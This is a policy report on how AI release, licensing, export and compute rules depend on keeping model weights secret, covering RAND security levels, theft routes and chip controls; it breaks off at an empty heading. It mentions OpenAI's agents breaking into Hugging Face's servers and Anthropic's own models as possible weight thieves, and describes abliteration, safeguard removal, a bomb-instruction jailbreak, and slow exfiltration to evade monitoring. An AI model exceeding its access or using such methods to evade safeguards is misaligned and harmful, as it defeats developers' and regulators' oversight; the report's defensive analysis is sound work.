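# How AI release, licensing and export rules depend on keeping model weights secret

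## What model weights are and why governance tools depend on who holds them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they own or rent, and customers use the models over the internet without receiving the weights. Most of the ways governments and companies control advanced AI depend on this arrangement. A developer can widen access in steps, turn some customers away or switch a model off, because nobody else can run it. If a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group copies the weights, the developer has no such control over the copy.

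### The file and what it takes to run it

California's 2025 law on large AI developers defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Large models have billions of weights. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means loading its weights into the memory of specialised chips and doing the arithmetic specified by its architecture, the structure the developer chose before training.

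RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights for protection because they combine the data, algorithms and computing power that went into a model. Anyone reproducing the model from scratch has to gather all of those again. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model (inference compute). RAND's figures date from the time of GPT-4, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million to train GPT-4, while RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output.

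A holder of weights can also change the model. One way is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples, such as text in a language the developer neglected. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged in its report on openly available weights that such customising typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Without any new data, holders can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, or merge several models into one.

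Weights suit rule-makers because they are stored in a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An employee can give away that know-how in a casual conversation, but no one can memorise a terabyte of weights. Most people who use a model, inside or outside the company, don't need to read its weights, so a developer can put the file behind an interface that returns answers and makes the weights hard to copy.

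### Open weights, closed weights and two kinds of safeguard

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only as a service. Its customers have API-only access, meaning they send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers but not the weights. Some arrangements fall between the two. A developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers, or let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the weights.

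Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distinguish an AI model, which consists of components such as code and weights, from an AI system, which adds the hardware and the user interface. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on questions and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for abuse.

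A copy of a model's weights keeps the model-level safeguards but loses every system-level one. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said that it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. If someone put the same questions to a stolen copy running elsewhere, nobody at Anthropic would see them.

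The refusals that do come with the weights are fragile. NTIA warned that hostile users can fine-tune safeguards out of an open model and then share the altered version. A related technique, "abliteration", edits a model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for the word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 entries, though that count doesn't show how well the altered models work.

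Users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Mindgard's staff got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce bomb-making instructions by interfering with its system instructions, the text that constrains how a model responds. The company behind a closed model writes that text and can guard it, but anyone who runs their own copy of a model can write it themselves.

Closed models are not necessarily safe, and releasing open ones is not necessarily a mistake. Users also "jailbreak" closed models with prompts that elicit forbidden answers, as NTIA acknowledged. System-level safeguards can block legitimate users too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

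### How long it takes to copy the file

The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. A model of a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so a line that carries one gigabit per second (10⁹ bits) needs

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

which is a little over two hours and thirteen minutes. Two bytes per parameter would double the time and half a byte would halve it. These are ideal figures, since no thief gets a whole line to himself at full speed.

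RAND treated the large size of frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, as a help to defenders, because a very large transfer is easier to notice and stop. That holds if someone is monitoring the traffic and the thief is in a hurry. A thief who spread a one-terabyte transfer over thirty days would need only about three megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream uses.

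Copying the weights also leaves the original file unchanged, and the developer's service keeps running. Unless a log or an alarm shows the transfer, the developer may learn of the theft only when the copy turns up somewhere, if it ever does.

### How a developer loses sole control

Outsiders can steal weights by breaking into the network of the developer, or of a cloud company that holds the weights for the developer, and sending the file out. An insider, such as an employee or a contractor, already has legitimate access and may not have to break in. In a leak, someone who received the file with permission passes it on or posts it. RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

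Misuse of login credentials is often called theft too, but it does not involve copying the weights. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at Google and the security firm Mandiant traced a trade in stolen API keys, the passwords that software uses to identify itself to a model's servers. One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of supposedly top models for about $60 a month. One of its suppliers made over 500,000 calls on a victim's account in under eight hours, leaving a bill of nearly $1 million.

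Jet Night has also announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked the keys, whereas nobody can revoke a copy of the weights. Stolen access still weakens the provider's safeguards while it lasts. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports the security company Symantec's finding that attackers who route their requests through a stranger's key or server stay anonymous and escape the account bans that a provider would impose. The filters still run, but the identity checks identify the victim instead of the attacker.

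Distillation copies a model's abilities without stealing its weights or a password. A rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which even perfect security around the original weights would not prevent. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The new model has its own weights, and the company that trained it decides what safeguards to add.

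Finally, a developer can deliberately give up control by publishing the weights, which is as irreversible as a leak. Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, and NTIA observed that people who have downloaded a file can keep sharing it even after a website removes it. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies once a model is public.

### Six tools and what each of them acts on

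Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and widening access in steps, so that problems appear while few people can cause them. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats staged release as a safety measure, and ALLAI's (2025) analysis of the Code lists staged access among the mitigations that a company can use to reduce a risk to an acceptable level. API-only access keeps the weights on the developer's machines. Usage policies are rules that customers accept when they sign up, and the developer enforces them by closing accounts.

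Under developer licensing, a state permits only approved companies to train or offer frontier models. SB 53 is not a licensing law, but it also regulates developers. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Stealing a model's weights does not make someone a frontier developer. A licensing scheme would have to treat the thief as an unlicensed holder, who has a copy of the model but is not bound by the developer's obligations.

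Export controls restrict what may leave a country or reach a foreign buyer. The law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a US framework, published in January 2025, that revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed-weight models. Shutdown and recall take a model out of service, by the developer's choice or on an authority's order. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

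The table shows whether each tool acts on the developer, on a stolen copy, or on the machine that runs the copy.

| Tool | On the developer? | On the stolen copy? | On the machine that runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Yes | No | No |
| API-only access | Yes | No | No |
| Usage policies | Yes, and through the developer on its customers | No | No |
| Developer licensing | Yes | No | No |
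| Export controls | Yes, as the exporter | In law, where a rule lists weights; physically, no | Yes, where the rules limit sales of chips |
| Shutdown and recall | Yes | No, only on copies the developer holds | No, unless the developer owns or rents it |

The crowding in the first column matches a broader pattern in the field. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Position* that frontier AI governance often centres on the model and on what its developer does before release. To a large extent, this approach depends on powerful closed models keeping a lead over open-weight ones, which are harder to restrain. They count export controls on chips among the few existing measures that work differently. They worry about progress in open models and in the software built around models, but a stolen frontier model would close the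 same gap at once for whoever held it.

### A premise that is only partly hidden

Lawmakers have noticed part of the problem. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against internal and external parties, and signatories of the EU Code commit to protecting their models from theft. The Code exempts models weaker than one already available for download, and the duty ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Its drafters evidently thought secrecy was worthwhile only while it kept people from getting capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

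The people who design the other governance tools rarely spell out what should happen if the protection of model weights fails. The 2024 RAND study describes planning for a stolen model as important but outside its scope. California's legislature came closest to addressing the question in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible. The law that passed in 2025 left it out.

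SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it.

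## The view that weights must be secured first

Many security engineers and several members of the US Congress think AI policy should start with protecting weights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that drafts security standards with staff from AI companies, argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that developing frontier AI safely depends on "strong security and containment".

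Those who want weights secured first argue that the other tools depend on secrecy, because a developer can't control a stolen copy. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley made a related point in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, arguing that if weights reach China, the loss is less like a stolen blueprint than like "a finished AI product" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, describes them as "uniquely defensible" because of their size.

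Security must come first because it takes so long, not just because it is necessary. A company can rewrite a usage policy in a day, but it needs years to put up a shielded building or persuade a chip maker to change a design. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) deal mainly with such requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the task force's first draft standard, because developers cannot add them at short notice. They want the strongest protection to be possible by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and a model that can do AI research would be worth more to a thief than any earlier one.

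### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most people in this debate use the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. They listed a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that nobody had made public. The routes fall into nine categories:

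- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing login credentials
- undermining the access-control system itself
- going around the main security system, for example through a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- reaching isolated networks, or eavesdropping
- physical access to the machines
- attacks through suppliers and the code they provide
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

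Good protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Encrypted storage won't help much if an employee who can read the weights takes a bribe.

For each route, the researchers asked how likely one operation by each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. They condensed the answers into scores from 1 to 5. Eight routes looked infeasible for crime syndicates and weaker attackers but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. Each of the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) is the protection a system needs against one class of attacker.

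| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
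| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, few and trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for level 5, the highest, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system does. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND ranks them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

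The levels rest on structured expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about defending against the most capable attackers. They largely accepted the measures for levels 1 and 2 and argued over details at level 3. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't resolve this disagreement, because most state operations that RAND's national security interviewees knew of had never become public. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

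### Work towards level 5

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025, aiming to make it possible for a company to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft standard, though according to its acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

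The draft, published in March 2026, adds requirements to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. They are designed to resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion, plus access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" for the machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails.

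The limit can work because weights are large and answers are small. Take a one-terabyte model and suppose the developer wants copying it to last a full year, even for a thief who controls the whole line:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second.

A token of plain text takes up about 32 bits, so that line could still carry nearly 8,000 tokens a second, enough for about 160 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That might suit a small research group but not a public service. The line's limited speed would also rule out training one model across several sites if the sites must exchange updates about as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest carrying the updates between buildings on encrypted drives once a day, but they list the problem as unsolved.

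Serving customers is harder still. The proposed network covers training and a company's internal use of its models. RAND thought in 2024 that offering a model to the public at level 5 needed more research. The chips aren't ready either. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and that chip makers' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

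The outlook has improved since 2024 for a narrower use, running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 facility for this purpose, with hardware links that pass data in only one direction, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build one today. Because the site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside, the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is still a design, and the proposed next step is detailed engineering and prototypes.

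Official standards are at an earlier stage. IAPS complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says such a standard has to protect against capable states and sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and offers basic recommendations. The agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) listed talks on the level 5 draft and a "RAND SL3 Standard".

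RAND has also extended its scheme to the know-how behind models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes for stealing that know-how, many of them through people, and defined five security levels to match those for weights. A company can aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, for example. But a rival who learns the methods can train a comparable model without stealing the weights, if it has the computers.

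### What developers promise and what the law requires

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights, if a model crossed a certain capability threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pausing development if it could not keep up with these safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety tier, ASL-3, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

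Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February 2026, centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One reason Anthropic gave for this split was RAND's judgement that a company probably can't reach security level 5 without government help. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models, so the possible thieves include AI systems as well as spies.

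OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. It adds that some safeguards lose much of their value to society if other developers don't adopt them. This is a serious problem for securing weights, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy of a comparable model.

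Legal requirements are less precise. California's SB 53 lets large developers define their own security measures. New York's legislature went further in 2025 with the RAISE Act, a bill that made the theft of a frontier model's weights a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act's Code of Practice, each signatory names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. None of these texts sets a RAND security level, so companies with different defences could all comply.

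In April 2026, Senators Banks and Grassley sent nine questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and two smaller developers. They asked whether each company believed it could "robustly secure" its weights against China, how many people had privileged access, how many of those were Chinese nationals, and whether the company would tell the government about a theft. The published letter set a deadline of 26 May, while Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gave 20 May.

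Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. He asked for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally and on their defences, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna warned that a theft by China could erase the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger everyone. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Alper also noted that few cases of stolen weights are known, while reports of distillation are common.

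On 7 October Banks wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and budget director Russell Vought. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he asked the Pentagon to find out which assets AI companies consider most sensitive and who can reach them, and to brief him on the staff and money it would need. Banks argued that private industry couldn't deal with insider threats alone. His main example was a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of economic espionage in a case about confidential AI technology. He cited no new espionage at the companies working with the military, and his letter imposes no duty on them. Banks also described to Fox a bipartisan provision in the annual defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats.

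### Security as a condition of training

A stronger version of the view is that nobody should train or deploy a model they can't protect. The condition has to apply to training because a thief can take the weights long before release. If a company waits until launch to improve its security, its weights may already have been stolen.

OpenAI applied part of this rule in August 2026. It said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber capability. According to Reuters, it then paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. This is the clearest case of a developer holding back work on an existing model because its protections fell short, but OpenAI itself wrote the controls and judged whether its teams met them. It began rolling out Astra on 3 September.

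On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed a model it hadn't started training. It moved pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and wrote that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

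Anthropic chose this delay voluntarily, and in February it dropped its commitment to stop regardless of what competitors do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists that change among the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company. Amodei now wants a law to create the missing obligation. Under his proposal, companies would assess their security risks before training a new frontier model, and regulators could block the training if they found the risk unacceptable, which would make weight security close to a licence condition.

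### Objections and replies

Strict security is expensive and slows research. RAND expected level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. The task force's draft puts every access point to the secure network in a shielded area, where people without the highest internal clearance need an escort. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called his company's launch delays costly, in the same month as its stock market debut. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead.

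Defenders of strict security reply that most researchers can work through copy-resistant interfaces, and that Anthropic's restricted clusters are only for its most sensitive models. The task force wants companies to build the facilities now and decide later whether to use them. This plan makes the expense easier to defend than the loss of speed, because a company that switches to level 5 will still slow down while its rivals keep their pace.

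Insiders are harder to defend against because they need access to do their work. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring, with two people required to approve critical operations. They call this the strongest arrangement a private company can manage, but doubt that it is enough for level 5. Banks and Grassley's questions about Chinese nationals rest on evidence that China's government puts pressure on people with family or money there. A headcount by nationality can show where employees might face such pressure, but it can't identify who has given in, and an employee of any nationality can take a bribe. Limits on what any one person can copy help protect against both coercion and bribery.

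Tight security can also shut out the people who check whether a model is safe. Outside testers need access, but RAND lists access approved by the organisation as one of the routes for human intelligence, meaning spies could use it. Some tests, such as studying a model's internal workings, require the weights themselves, and the task force's draft allows these only inside an enclave. Testers who only need to question a model can do so through an interface. For those who need more, Amodei's proposal includes independent evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The company could then vet and monitor them like its own staff, but it would also control the conditions under which they work.

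The most basic doubt is whether any private company can hold out against a determined state. The task force expects that, without a change of course, level 5 will not arrive before AI systems automate AI research. If a state's top-priority operation will always succeed, making other rules wait for security means waiting indefinitely. Supporters can answer that lower levels still stop criminals and many states, and that forcing an attacker to mount a rare and expensive operation reduces the number of thefts. RAND's 2026 design suggests that level 5 is already achievable for running some models.

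Both RAND and Banks look to government for help with the rest. But RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign intelligence service is stealing the weights in secret. RAND warned that weights would be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

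## The view that control should move to computing power

A government or a gang that gets hold of a model's weights can copy them for free, but it can't run them without chips. Researchers in compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs, think the rules should apply to the use of chips. Anyone who ran a powerful model would then have the same obligations, whether they had trained, downloaded or stolen it.

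### Why chips are easier to control than files

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the founding case for this view. It describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, with an extremely concentrated supply chain. A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse a buyer, and officials can count chips and add up their performance. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so rules that bind a few companies reach most of the supply. Governments could use this leverage to see who is building what, steer chips towards beneficial uses and enforce bans. Stolen model weights are harder to control because the file has no fixed location and can be passed on without a sale.

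In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) compares model weights to encryption software rather than to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical equipment because officials can trace it. Governments tried to stop exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed because anyone could copy the code. He concludes that rules should apply to the hardware that runs a model.

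Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is writing about published models, not stolen ones. He worries that restricting open-weight models would leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign cloud providers and push users towards unmonitored tools. His comparison also applies to a stolen copy that a thief posts online. It fits less well when a spy agency keeps the weights to itself, because then they aren't spreading. The case for monitoring computers is stronger there, but the agency owns the computers that would be monitored.

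### What running the model costs a thief

Chips matter more if a model needs a lot of computing for each answer. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, gave better answers when it reasoned for longer, which uses more inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what would happen if training stayed at about the scale of GPT-4 while the inference spent on each task grew a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated was falling about fourfold each year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone using the model on a scale similar to that of today's leading models.

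Ord offers a rule of thumb for how the two kinds of computing trade off, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference

By this rule, increasing inference a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, is equivalent to increasing training compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. A thief who lacks the computing power for the extra inference would have a model that performs as if it had been trained with about a twenty-fifth of the compute. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in some maths and programming, and many methods stop improving after a point.

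His argument also depends on when developers use inference compute. If they use it during training, the weights capture the benefit. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, trained itself to predict the results of the search, and repeated the cycle many times. Someone who stole the final weights would get the benefit of all that searching without having to repeat it. Ord calls the effects of this kind of scaling on governance more ambiguous.

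Later work suggests ways to cut the inference bill. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation lets smaller models inherit a larger one's performance. Someone with stolen weights could distil the model without sending a provider a large number of queries that it might notice. Gomes also cites Stanford University's estimate that inference at the level of GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. But part of that drop came from newer, smaller models, and a thief would have only the stolen one. The fall in hardware costs that he cites from the same report, about 30% a year, is a better guide to what the thief would save.

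If Ord is right, a thief depends more on chips, but those chips are also harder to watch. Training works best with the chips in one place, while inference can run at many sites, so tracking the largest data centres reveals less. The EU's AI Act, like California's SB 53, relies on a threshold of training compute (10²⁵ operations in the EU's case), which a thief never has to cross. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes today's compute governance as "a governance of training" and calls for rules on inference. It finds that technical proposals for verifying inference and policy proposals for regulating it have developed largely separately.

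### Limits on chip sales

The oldest way to control computing power is the export licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), buyers with US headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on the products, quantities and destinations. The same rule removed an earlier control on exporting weights.

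Smugglers get around these limits. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers. The US government also loosens the limits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, its most advanced chip approved for China. The number of chips a Chinese holder of stolen weights could use therefore depends on US trade policy as well as on enforcement.

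### Identity checks and the Remote Access Security Act

For years, companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

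The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology as it does physical exports, with licences and penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

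BIS went ahead without it. Its November rule works through the companies that supply the chips:

1. Before shipping advanced chips to a data centre abroad, the supplier asks how the centre checks its customers, including who owns them.
2. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.
3. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.
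4. The centre itself needs authorisation if it starts such a service later with chips it already has.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That is a small cluster for training a frontier model, but running one copy of a one-terabyte model takes a few dozen such chips at most. BIS adds up chips at separate sites only if the sites share resources and workloads. A company could run a copy of stolen weights at each of several unconnected data centres and perhaps stay under the limit at all of them.

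The rule's legal basis is also shaky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. Congress may still pass one. In early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed to add to the annual defence bill the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Congress still had to pass the package.

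### Reporting and verification built into chips

Knowing a customer's name doesn't show where the chips are, so Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers. It reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends the data to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also use attestation, a cryptographic proof from the hardware that it is genuine and correctly configured. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt the tool, which covered more than 100,000 chips at the time.

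Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian towns across the strait. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders also cleared for the defence bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Both measures deal with where a chip is and don't show which model it is running.

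Gomes wants chips that can do more than that. He favours a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use it. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules and update them. He proposes three to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
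- The most capable models run only as approved instances tied to particular hardware, so that nobody can make working duplicates.
- Chips check in at regular intervals, and lose some of their capability if they miss the deadline.

Offline machines, such as military ones, could hold a licence that the chip checks locally and someone renews periodically. Unlike the training record, tying models to hardware would catch someone who only runs a stolen model, provided that every chip able to run the model enforced the rule. Gomes takes part of the technology for this from research prototypes, and that part is far from ready. In tests of one prototype, researchers timed how long it took to move protected programs holding up to 16 kilobytes of data, and a one-terabyte model is about 60 million times larger. Most systems that protect a running program this way also use ordinary processors, which averaged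 a twelfth of the speed of AI chips in one test of DeepSeek's models.

Gomes also lists limits on unapproved workloads as a defence against large-scale misuse. These limits would affect a stolen copy most directly, because a chip would run an unrecognised model slowly or not at all. But he leaves them out of his opening rules, which he says don't restrict how anyone deploys a model.

### How the controls hold up against different thieves

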